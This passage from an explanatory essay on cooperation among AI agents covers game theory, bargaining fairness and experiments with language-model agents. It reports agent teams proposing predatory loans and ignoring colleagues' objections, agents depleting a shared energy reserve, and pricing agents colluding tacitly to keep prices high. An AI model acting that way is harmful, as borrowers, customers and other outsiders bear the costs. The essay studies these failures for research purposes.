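The part with IA adds up how far each of the *n* agents is from its principal's preferences, giving more weight to principals with more at stake (K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance). The next part, w₀ − w_ε, is the damage the agents' individual mistakes can do, where *w* without a hat is the agents' own average payoff. The part with CC is the loss from failing to cooperate, measured from the worst equilibrium, w₀, to the best the agents could achieve. The factor r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. The remainder R accounts for agents that jointly give some principals more weight than the welfare measure does.

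Proving that the agents are perfectly aligned removes the first part, and if they also make no mistakes, the second part is zero. For the farms, R is also zero, which leaves (1 − CC) × 2. If the agents have no ability to cooperate, CC is 0 and the limit is 2, which is exactly what each farmer loses. If they could cooperate well enough to raise CC to 0.5, the farmers would get at least 2 each on average. Better alignment can't reduce this part of the loss, because the agents are already perfectly aligned.

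### When the gain needs a rule

The tank example makes cooperation look simpler than it often is, because both farmers would gain if both agents held back. In Sourbut and colleagues' own example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. Congestion reduces the value to each car by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beachfront road. In the paper, one passenger prefers the sea view, but her car doesn't share that preference. Suppose instead that both passengers share their cars' preferences exactly.

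Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does: 3 instead of 2 if the other car is also on the motorway, and 6 instead of 0 if it isn't. Both therefore take the motorway, and each passenger gets 3. If the cars split up, the average rises to 4, but the passenger on the motorway gets 6 while the one on the beachfront gets 2, which is 1 less than before. Unlike the farmers' equilibrium, the traffic jam is Pareto-efficient if the cars can only choose among these four outcomes, because every alternative makes at least one passenger worse off.

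Both passengers can gain from splitting up if the one on the motorway compensates the other. If money is worth the same to both, any payment between 1 and 3 leaves neither with less than 3, and a payment of 2 leaves each with 4. They could also take turns on the motorway, which averages 4 each over two trips. Either way, they need a rule and some reason to keep it. Once a passenger has had the empty motorway, she would do best by not paying, so a car that pursues only her payoff will not pay on her behalf. Even if both accept the principle of compensation, they may still disagree about how much between 1 and 3 to pay.

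Proposition 3 describes what happens if the agents do cooperate perfectly. If IC = 1 for every agent and CC = 1, they reach the highest average of their own payoffs. If each agent is also perfectly aligned with its principal (IA = 1), the outcome is Pareto-efficient for the principals. It has the highest average payoff for the principals only under a further condition:

$$\hat m^i=r\cdot m^i\quad\text{for every }i$$

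In this condition, m̂ is the size of a principal's payoffs, *m* is the size of her agent's, and *r* has to be the same for everyone. The condition matters because two scales can express the same preferences. Suppose the last appointment at the clinic would raise Ann's health by 1 point and Ben's by 4. If Ann's assistant used a scale of 100 points instead of ten, it would record her gain as 10 and still rank every option as she does. But two assistants maximising the sum of their scores would now give the slot to Ann, and their patients' total on the original scale would be 8 instead of 11. The result is efficient, since moving the slot to Ben would make Ann worse off. Sourbut and colleagues had to add the condition because perfect alignment and perfect cooperation don't determine how much each person counts.

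### What language models do with a shared resource

Lemma 2 is proved mathematically, so experiments can't confirm or refute it, but they can show whether AI agents get into or out of situations like these. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language models shared a renewable resource, and most groups failed to preserve it.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model played households that generate electricity by day and use it at night. Each household needed 10 kWh a night and had 7.25 kWh left over from the day. It could draw the difference from a shared reserve or cut back its use, and it could also contribute to the reserve. The public grid met any remaining demand. The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own electricity service going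 throughout the run. They warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, but didn't ask the agents to protect the reserve. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken.

The reserve held up to 60 kWh and renewed itself fastest when half full. Together, the four households needed 11 kWh from it each round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how fast it renewed and gave each model ten 24-round runs per condition. When the maximum renewal was at least 11 kWh a round, all three models kept the reserve in good condition. When it was lower, all three drained the reserve. The scores below are the average shortfall from the half-full level, where 0 means no shortfall and 1 means an empty reserve.

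| | Demand 10% above fastest renewal | Demand 20% above fastest renewal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Computed: self-interested and patient | 0 | 0 |
| Computed: self-interested and impatient | 0.36 | 0.58 |

In the harsher condition, the average reserve dropped below half between the fifth and seventh rounds. After that, the households relied more on the grid, and the reserve lost some of its capacity.

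The last two rows come from a calculation of what four agents would do if each cared only about its own service. The patient agents value service in the next round at 95% of service now, so service ten rounds away counts for about 60%. The impatient agents value it at 90%, which leaves about 35% after ten rounds. The patient agents preserve the reserve even though they are selfish, because each will need it later.

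This makes the experiment a poor test of Lemma 2, even though each agent had its own goal. In the farmers' dilemma, each agent already does as well as it can for its farmer. Here, agents that served their own households well over the long run would have kept the reserve, and the language models didn't. Because the prompt told them to think of the whole run, the more natural reading is that they served their own households badly as well as each other's. It's also possible that they gave later service little weight, since the prompt didn't specify how much it should count. If the first reading is right, better individual agents might have avoided some of the loss. Two of the three models are lightweight versions of their makers' models. Stronger reasoning may not be enough, though, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it didn't reliably lead to cooperation.

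### Teams with one goal

Other experiments put agents on the same team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model with a team of copies of it on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting projects based on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies. The other two were software projects: a news recommender and a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In all 12 tasks, better business results tended to come at the expense of ethics, which for the consulting projects meant following the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better for the business than a single agent but worse on ethics.

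In a blog post with the same title, Shen and colleagues describe a bank that wants to earn more from consumer loans. A single model refused to target the most profitable customers, identifying this as predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of the same models proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

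Refusals explained only part of the difference. Single models scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and still scored 2.27 points higher after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals, without knowing which came from teams, also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. But the gap depended on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared for the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same for the news recommender. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap.

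The bank asked for profit, and the team served that goal better than the single model did, so it would be misleading to call the team disloyal. The people who stood to lose were borrowers, who had no agent on the team. So the study is about harm to outsiders and fidelity to a developer's principles. It doesn't show principals making each other worse off through their agents.

The transcripts show some of the ways a group can lose sight of a concern that its members have when they work alone. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal. When some agents objected by email, others ignored them or stopped writing to them.

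Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and for remedies. They returned to the sepsis task and set explicit targets of catching at least 95% of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant treating at least 27 patients, which would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms. The agents had to decide which target to sacrifice. A single model generally gave more weight to catching cases than a team of one manager and eight programmers did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single model. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On the news recommender,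 Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from its members' capability.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd often fail to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the single model's advantage over the team by 84%. The evidence was weaker for the news recommender. A good agent should often stay within its assigned task, since rewriting other people's work may cause harm. But if every agent does this, there may be nobody left to check the work as a whole.

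Most of the obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having agents review each other's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every programmer that safety was its personal responsibility. A group chat partly helped some models. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the authority to enforce them, including by changing the others' code. This brought the teams close to the single model's behaviour in almost every case, though teams of Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the recommender. All the models came from Anthropic. The remedy also depends on a manager who can appoint an enforcer, which the two farmers don't have.

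Neither study tests the theorem, because each team of agents worked for one client, so the agents had no principals with competing interests. The models also weren't perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies do illustrate the broader point that alignment "does not compose by default", as Shen and colleagues put it.

### Would aligned agents arrange the cooperation themselves?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch set off a long dispute in 2021 with a post called *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. A multipolar world has many powerful AI systems instead of a single dominant one. In Critch's story, companies automate one function after another, including management, and trade with each other faster and faster. Eventually people lose control of an economy that is using up what they need to live. No company can stop this alone, because its competitors would overtake it.

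In the discussion under the post, one side held that truly aligned agents would prevent such an outcome. Since nobody wants it, the agents would see it coming, warn people, and negotiate a way out. On this view, such a disaster would show that the agents had been misaligned. The other side held that competition can defeat these efforts even if every agent is loyal.

Lemma 2 doesn't show which of them is right, because it applies to agents that take the game as given, while the optimists expect agents to change it. In the terms of Theorem 1, the optimists expect collective capability to be high. Sourbut and colleagues' measure of it is deliberately neutral about how agents achieve this, whether through commitments, communication, norms or institutions. Whether the optimists are right depends on several assumptions, which the example of the two farms can illustrate.

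The optimists have to assume that agents can make binding commitments. Suppose each farm's agent deposits 2 with a bank, which returns the money only if the agent holds back. Drawing freely is now worth 2 instead of 4 if the other agent holds back, and −1 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Holding back is still worth 3 or 0, so it is now the better choice in both cases. If the contract takes effect only when both agents sign, both have reason to sign. But this works only if the bank is honest and can read the water meters. A promise without a deposit wouldn't change the better choice, because drawing freely would still be worth 1 more. Proof of alignment may even make a promise less convincing. If the other farmer knows that an agent always does what is best for its principal, she also knows that it will break a promise for a gain, unless its principal wants the promise kept or would suffer for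 the breach.

The pessimists must assume that such contracts are unavailable or that somebody important won't join them. This is more plausible with a thousand farms than with two. A farm that refuses to sign still benefits from the water the others leave in the tank, and if the contract requires everyone's signature, any one farm can block it.

The optimists also assume that agents can communicate. The agents in the energy experiment couldn't, so their failure is only weak evidence against the optimists. The group chat in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment is more discouraging, since it helped only some models even though the agents had no opposed interests. Perfectly aligned agents might use a chat better, but they would still need a way to verify what they told each other, because an agent that wanted to draw freely would also say that it was holding back. And agents that can make private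 agreements may use them against third parties, as when sellers agree to keep prices high.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that aligning each agent is not enough. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three competing reservation systems that make phantom bookings in San Francisco to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking. On a Friday evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though each system does its job flawlessly. The users would all be better off if the systems agreed to stop, but a situation like this may have several equilibria, some much worse than others, and the paper argues that decentralised choices don't guarantee a good one. Trivedi and colleagues also think that greater capability can make matters worse, because more capable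 systems exploit opportunities faster.

If the farms share the tank for years, each agent can hold back for as long as the other does, and draw freely for ever after if the other breaks the arrangement. Let *d* be how much each round counts compared with the one before it. Holding back is worth 3 / (1 − *d*) in total, while breaking the arrangement is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more, so the agents don't have to be very patient, but they must notice when the other breaks the arrangement, and the farms must survive long enough for later rounds to matter. Drawing freely in every round also remains an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the other to draw freely for ever has no reason to hold back.

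Competition may not leave enough time to reach an agreement. Suppose two equally large groups of companies differ in how much they automate. The cautious group keeps people in charge and grows by 5% a year, while the other grows by 10%. After 20 years, the cautious group has only 28% of the total. If caution slows annual growth by half a percentage point instead of five, it still has 48%. The pessimists therefore have to assume that caution slows growth a lot or that agreement takes a long time. The second assumption has some support, since Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change an AI system within days, whereas laws, skills and customs take months or years to adjust. The optimists can reply that aligned agents would speed up negotiation too. Faster negotiation would help the farmers draft an agreement, but they would still need a meter they both trust and a bank that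 will keep the deposit, and neither farmer can provide these just by giving her own agent better instructions.

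## When several cooperative outcomes are possible, which one is fair?

Suppose the two farmers get a meter they both trust and a bank that keeps their deposits, so that any agreement they make will hold. They still have to choose an agreement. That was easy when the only cooperative outcome was a harvest of 3 each. Often, though, many outcomes are better for both parties than no agreement, and the parties disagree about which is best. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem. To describe one, we need to know the possible pairs of payoffs and each party's fallback, which is what she gets if they can't agree.

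Say the farmers, Alma and Beth, plan a shared pump that will deliver 500 units of water. Alma needs 5 units to grow a crate of vegetables. Beth needs 6, and she has land for only 50 crates. If Alma grows *a* crates and Beth grows *b*, the possible outcomes are those with

$$5a+6b\le 500,\qquad b\le 50$$

Neither can build the pump alone, and nothing grows without it, so the fallback is (0, 0). Assume also that neither can pay the other in money or vegetables. The Pareto-efficient outcomes then lie on a line from (40, 50) to (100, 0). Perfectly aligned agents that cooperate perfectly will end up somewhere on this line, but alignment and cooperation don't determine where.

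### Four ways to share the water

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list four well-known rules for choosing.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that we multiply the parties' gains over their fallbacks and choose the outcome with the largest product. Here, each farmer would get half the water, so Alma would grow 50 crates and Beth 41.7. According to *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024), Nash's is the only solution for two parties that meets four conditions: nothing goes to waste, parties in identical positions get the same, changing the units of payoff doesn't change the outcome, and neither does removing an option that nobody would have chosen. A more practical argument for it is a proof, cited in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), that rational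 parties who take turns making offers approach this outcome as they lose less from delay.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's 1975 rule gives each party the same fraction of the most they could gain, on the principle that someone who could gain more should get more. Alma could gain 100 crates and Beth 50, so they get 62.5% of those amounts, or 62.5 and 31.25 crates. If Beth had enough land to use all the water, the rule would give her 41.7 crates instead of 31.25. She could grow 41.7 crates on the land she already has, so the extra land would increase her share even though she wouldn't use it. Under Nash's rule, the extra land would not change her share.

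The egalitarian rule gives both farmers the same gain, 45.5 crates each. The utilitarian rule maximizes the total by giving all the water to Alma, who needs less of it per crate. Beth gets nothing, so she has no reason to sign. This outcome would be more attractive if the farmers could share the vegetables afterwards, since they would have 100 crates to divide. But they would then have to bargain over the crates instead of the water.

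The egalitarian and utilitarian rules both require us to compare people's welfare. So far, we have treated a crate as worth the same to either farmer. Suppose Beth is poorer and each crate matters twice as much to her. The egalitarian rule now gives her fewer crates, because she needs only half as many to gain as much as Alma. The utilitarian rule gives her all the water she can use. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule choose the same division as before. That is an advantage for anyone who doubts that we can compare people's welfare, but neither rule can take Beth's poverty into account.

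| Rule | Crates for Alma and Beth | If Beth's crates count double | If Beth's fallback is 20 crates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | 50 and 41.7 | 50 and 41.7 | 40 and 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62.5 and 31.25 | 62.5 and 31.25 | 51.6 and 40.4 |
| Egalitarian | 45.5 and 45.5 | 62.5 and 31.25 | 40 and 50 |
| Utilitarian | 100 and 0 | 40 and 50 | 76 and 20 |

In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), people who judged possible compromises favoured the one with the largest product of the parties' utilities over the one with the largest sum when the two differed. This is some evidence about what people find fair, but it doesn't show that they are right.

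### Should bargaining power count?

In the last column of the table, Beth has an old well. It would water 20 crates if the deal fell through, but it will run dry once the pump starts. To apply Nash's rule, we now multiply *a* by *b* − 20, and the largest product is at (40, 50). Beth gets 8.3 more crates than she would without the well, and Alma gets 10 fewer, even though neither of them will use it.

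The less controversial effect of a fallback is to set a floor. Beth won't sign for fewer than 20 crates, so the utilitarian rule can give Alma at most 76. But a fallback can also raise a share that is already above the floor. Nash's rule gave Beth far more than 20 crates even without the well, and the well still increased her share. Each extra crate that the well could water adds half a crate to what she gets, until she runs out of land. An agent that served her perfectly would therefore suggest that she put several crates' worth of work into digging a well just so that she could threaten to use it.

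In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier lets some bargaining power count. He thinks rational parties would minimize the largest relative concession, which is the fraction of her greatest possible gain that a party gives up. With two parties, this gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. In the case without the well, each farmer gives up 37.5%. But a party's fallback may not include an advantage she gained by making the other party worse off. Beth therefore gets 40.4 crates if she dug the well on her own land without affecting Alma, but 31.25 if she filled it by diverting Alma's stream, because then the well doesn't count. Gauthier's reason for this restriction is partly that it makes agreements more stable. He imagines slaves who agree to keep serving their masters in return for an end to coercion. Once the coercion stops, they have no reason to keep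 the agreement.

John Rawls goes further in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice at all, since people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning. He criticises an example by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which a pianist and a trumpeter disturb each other when they play on the same evening. The trumpeter minds the noise less, so he can threaten to play anyway, and Braithwaite's solution gives him more evenings. Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong if a person gets more time to play because he tolerates noise better. He instead asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own talents, wealth or position, and argues that they would allow inequalities only if these benefit the worst-off.

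Rawls meant this principle for a society's basic institutions, not private deals, and he compared people's shares of things like income rather than their welfare. So he would probably ask first who should own wells and water. If we applied his principle directly to the farmers anyway, it would favour 45.5 crates each, with or without the well.

The economist Ken Binmore, in *Natural Justice* (2005), also has people bargain as if they didn't know who they would be, but he keeps their real fallbacks. He thinks fairness norms evolved because they help people settle quickly on one of many possible equilibria. He also thinks no outside power enforces a society's basic agreements, so an agreement that ignored what the strong could get by walking away wouldn't last. In the short run, he expects people to share gains equally by their culture's standard of comparison. Over time, that standard adapts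 to bargaining power until the result matches Nash's. Without the well, Alma and Beth would start at 45.5 crates each and gradually move towards 50 and 41.7, as people came to regard six of Alma's crates as equal to five of Beth's.

Binmore's account is strongest as a prediction. If he is right, it identifies which agreements will survive, and a principle that nobody can sustain isn't much use. But an arrangement can be stable because one side is too weak to object, and Rawls would deny that this makes it fair. Rawls has to explain why Beth, who knows she has a well, should be bound by what she would have chosen without knowing that. He relies on people having a sense of justice. An agent that pursues only its principal's payoff has none, so a deal between two such agents will probably look the way Binmore predicts unless their principals instruct them differently.

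### When agents follow different fairness norms

Principals might well instruct their agents otherwise. Suppose each farmer tells her agent to seek a fair deal, but Alma thinks fairness means the largest total and Beth thinks it means equal gains. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and they classify games by how much of it they allow.

In a pure coordination game, the parties only need to choose the same thing, but in a bargaining problem they disagree about which of the efficient equilibria is best. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together, and both get nothing if they go to different ones. If Bach is worth 3 to the first and 2 to the second, and Stravinsky is worth 2 and 3, the game is symmetric, so tossing a coin is fair by any impartial standard. If Bach is instead worth 4 and 1, and Stravinsky 2 and 2, different standards favor different choices. Bach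 has the largest sum, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off friend, and a coin toss has the largest product of expected payoffs (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either concert). Some outcomes are still unreasonable by every impartial standard, such as (1, 11) when (15, 10) is the alternative.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play each other. One of their training methods produces an agent that cooperates by maximising a chosen welfare function and punishes a partner that deviates. In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In asymmetric bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a norm, and much worse if they didn't.

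In one of these games, two agents move around a grid collecting coins. Both agents must step on some coins together to collect them, and these coins benefit one agent more than the other. Each agent can also take certain coins alone. An agent that maximises the total reward always goes for the joint coins. An agent that dislikes inequality expects the less favoured player to take a coin alone now and then. The agent maximising the total can mistake this for cheating and punish it, although its partner is also trying to be fair.

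Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a *norm-adaptive* agent, which accepts several norms instead of one. If its partner seems to be following a different norm, it picks again from its own list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the norms on that list. The scores below are for the coin game. A score of 1 means the agents did as well as possible by at least one of the two norms, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

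| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts: largest total | Second agent accepts: less inequality | Second agent accepts: either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Adaptive agents avoid the collapse to 0.12. But the score was 0.92 when the norms were swapped, so disagreement about fairness doesn't always lead to a low score. This may be because each agent's norm then favours the other player, and two overly generous agents don't come into conflict.

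An agent that accepts either norm is at a disadvantage, because it will end up following the norm of a partner that accepts only one. In the concert game, the friend who prefers Bach does best by sending an agent that insists on Bach, provided the other friend sends a flexible one. If both send stubborn agents, neither hears any music. The friends now have to bargain over who will be flexible. Stastny and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind remains even if the agents can communicate. Each of their agents also knew exactly what every outcome was worth to the other, which real agents may not know.

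Language models make the disagreement harder to study because it isn't always clear which norm they follow. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), agents with opposed ethical frameworks drawn from philosophical texts negotiated over how to divide resources. No division could suit all of them, and they didn't consistently stick to their frameworks. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models asked to divide goods among other people put efficiency ahead of equality. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred equal divisions when they had to pick the fairest option from a list. So the wording of a request can change which principle a model applies, even if the user never meant to choose one.

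Some agents avoid the question by splitting everything equally. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents needed shared resources for different projects and asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds. Nearly half of those rounds ended suboptimally because an unequal division would have suited the projects better. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), agents easily agreed on sales, but only about 8% of the deals that Claude and GPT-5.4 made were both efficient and reasonably balanced.

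Current agents are also poor at using bargaining power. The language models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) made larger concessions when their position was strong than when it was weak. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues had two copies of a model cross a board by paying with coloured chips. On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. Without contracts, none of the six models ever left both players better off than their fallbacks on these boards. Enforceable contracts about who would pay for which square raised the weaker player's reward by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Rawls might approve of that result, but it arose because the stronger player's agent failed to use its advantage. The form of the contract also mattered. When the players negotiated over points instead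 of squares, 39% of these boards ended with only one player receiving any points from the other.

### When one side has the better agent

Unlike a well, a stronger agent gives a farmer an advantage without improving her fallback. Economists sometimes represent bargaining skill by giving one party's gain more weight in Nash's product. If Alma's agent is skilled enough to give her gain twice the weight of Beth's, the farmers split the water two to one, and Alma grows 66.7 crates to Beth's 27.8. The outcome is still efficient, but none of the four rules justifies the difference, since all of them treat the parties impartially. Gauthier's theory doesn't either, because he assumes that the bargainers are equally rational.

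Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real people and their belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and agents with $100 each then traded for them without further instructions. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

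The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. They gave these ratings after seeing their results from all four markets, but before learning how the markets differed. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The sample was small, and the participants were volunteers from one company. They may also have noticed but not cared much, since many just wanted to get rid of things, while someone selling a house would have more reason to care.

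*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated larger purchases, including cars and homes. Compared with negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator, using a weaker model as the buyer raised prices by 1–2%, while using one as the seller lowered them by 7–14%. The simulations included no human principals who could have noticed these losses. Some weaker agents also ignored their instructions; Qwen2.5-7B, for example, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases. Provable goal alignment would eliminate such violations, but an agent that stays within budget can still negotiate poorly.

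More capable agents don't always get a larger share, though. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from three companies. In each, a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who didn't. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19% of the time, and the most capable never did. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one also got a larger share. But Alibaba's highly capable flagship model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, the worst result of any flagship seller.

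The biggest influence on the division was how patient the prompts told the agents to be. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers explains why patience is worth so much. If each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth to the two parties by factors of *d*₁ and *d*₂, the party who makes the first offer gets

$$\frac{1-d_2}{1-d_1 d_2}$$

of the total. When both factors are 0.9, this is 53%. If the second party's factor drops to 0.8, it rises to 71%. People are often impatient because they are poor and need the money now, so this kind of bargaining power can make existing inequality worse. Liang and Xu point out that an agent doesn't have to be as impatient as its principal. A poor seller could send an agent that bargains as if she had all the time in the world, although she would still bear the cost of any delay.

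Simply using an agent may also be a disadvantage. In the experiment reported in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players described as AI earned about 18% less than players described as human when both were in the same group. The gap also appeared when the AI players were described as delegates for humans. Since the experiment isolated the effect of the description, a more skilful agent might not avoid this penalty.

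Giving everyone the same agent would be one remedy, but buyers and sellers would disagree about which agent to use. When Liang and Xu put the same model on both sides, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alma and Beth could avoid a contest between agents' skills by having a single system apply one of the four rules to their payoffs and fallbacks. They would have to report these honestly, and they would first need a fair way to choose the rule.

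## Is more cooperation always better?

Alma and Beth's bargain over the pump affected only the two of them, but many agreements affect people who have no part in them. Suppose two bakeries sell the same bread in a small town. A loaf costs $1 to make, and each bakery can charge $3 or $4. Every day, 200 customers would buy a loaf at $3, but 20 of them would rather go without than pay $4. Customers go to the cheaper bakery, or divide equally between the two if the prices are the same. One bakery's daily profit looks like this:

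| | The other charges $4 | The other charges $3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It charges $4 | $270 | $0 |
| It charges $3 | $400 | $200 |

This is a social dilemma like the one the farmers had with their tank. If the bakeries cooperate and charge $4, they make $140 more between them than if both charge $3. But 180 customers pay an extra dollar and 20 get no bread, so the customers lose more than the bakeries gain. The table leaves out the customers' loss because it covers only the bakeries.

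Anything that would help the farmers save water, such as a deposit with a bank or patience, would also help the bakeries keep bread expensive. If each bakery would respond to a price cut by charging $3 from then on, the price can stay at $4 as long as they value tomorrow's profit at least 65% as much as today's. The bakers can do this without ever speaking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion.

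### Programs that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple pricing programs would discover such a strategy by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the expected long-run profit from each price in each situation. A program starts by choosing prices at random, corrects its table after every round, and gradually settles on the prices with the highest expected profit. With two firms, 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, the table covers 225 situations and has 3,375 entries to learn. The programs' only goal was profit, and they had no way to communicate and no prior knowledge of the market.

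Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where π̄ is a firm's average profit after learning, πᴺ is its profit under competition and πᴹ is its profit if both firms act like a single monopolist. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. Across all the learning settings they tried, the average gain was between 0.7 and 0.9.

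High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. But they responded to a price cut with cuts of their own, then slowly returned to the old price. When the next round's profit counted only 35% as much as the current round's, the gain fell to 0.16, of which about 0.12 could be an effect of rounding prices. So the programs kept prices high mainly when future punishment was worth avoiding.

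The learning was very slow, though. With medium settings, it took 850,000 rounds on average, which would be more than 2,300 years for a bakery that changed its price once a day.

Some evidence comes from real markets. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Profit margins rose at stations that seemed to have adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern therefore suggests weaker competition, although it doesn't show what strategies the software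 used.

Language models don't need long training to keep prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and didn't mention collusion. Competition would have led to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.92. Agents told that pricing below the competitor usually sells more averaged 1.69. Agents that were instead warned against undermining profitability charged more, in some runs more than a monopolist would. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability warning in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, which is 71% of the way from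 the competitive price to the monopoly price, and profits rose 43% of the way to the monopoly level.

The agents sometimes wrote in their notes about wanting to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. It chose substantially higher prices. So a merchant could raise prices for her customers by putting a few harmless-looking words in a prompt.

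Prices also depend on what information the models see and how often they set prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market like the one for bread, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs end up pricing close to cost in such a market. Language models kept prices high when they set a new price every round after seeing a full history of both firms' prices. Two models moved towards competition when each instead saw a summary of its own profits and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds. The second arrangement is cheaper to run, so a firm might choose it to save money and unintentionally lower the price of bread.

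High prices may also be harder to sustain between agents that differ. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), most earlier studies used identical or nearly identical agents, and differences in patience undermine collusion because the impatient agent has more to gain from a price cut. If one bakery is close to bankruptcy and values tomorrow's profit at half of today's, it will undercut the other bakery, however patient that one is. But language models don't necessarily become impatient when told to. When Fish and colleagues instructed them to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price hardly changed.

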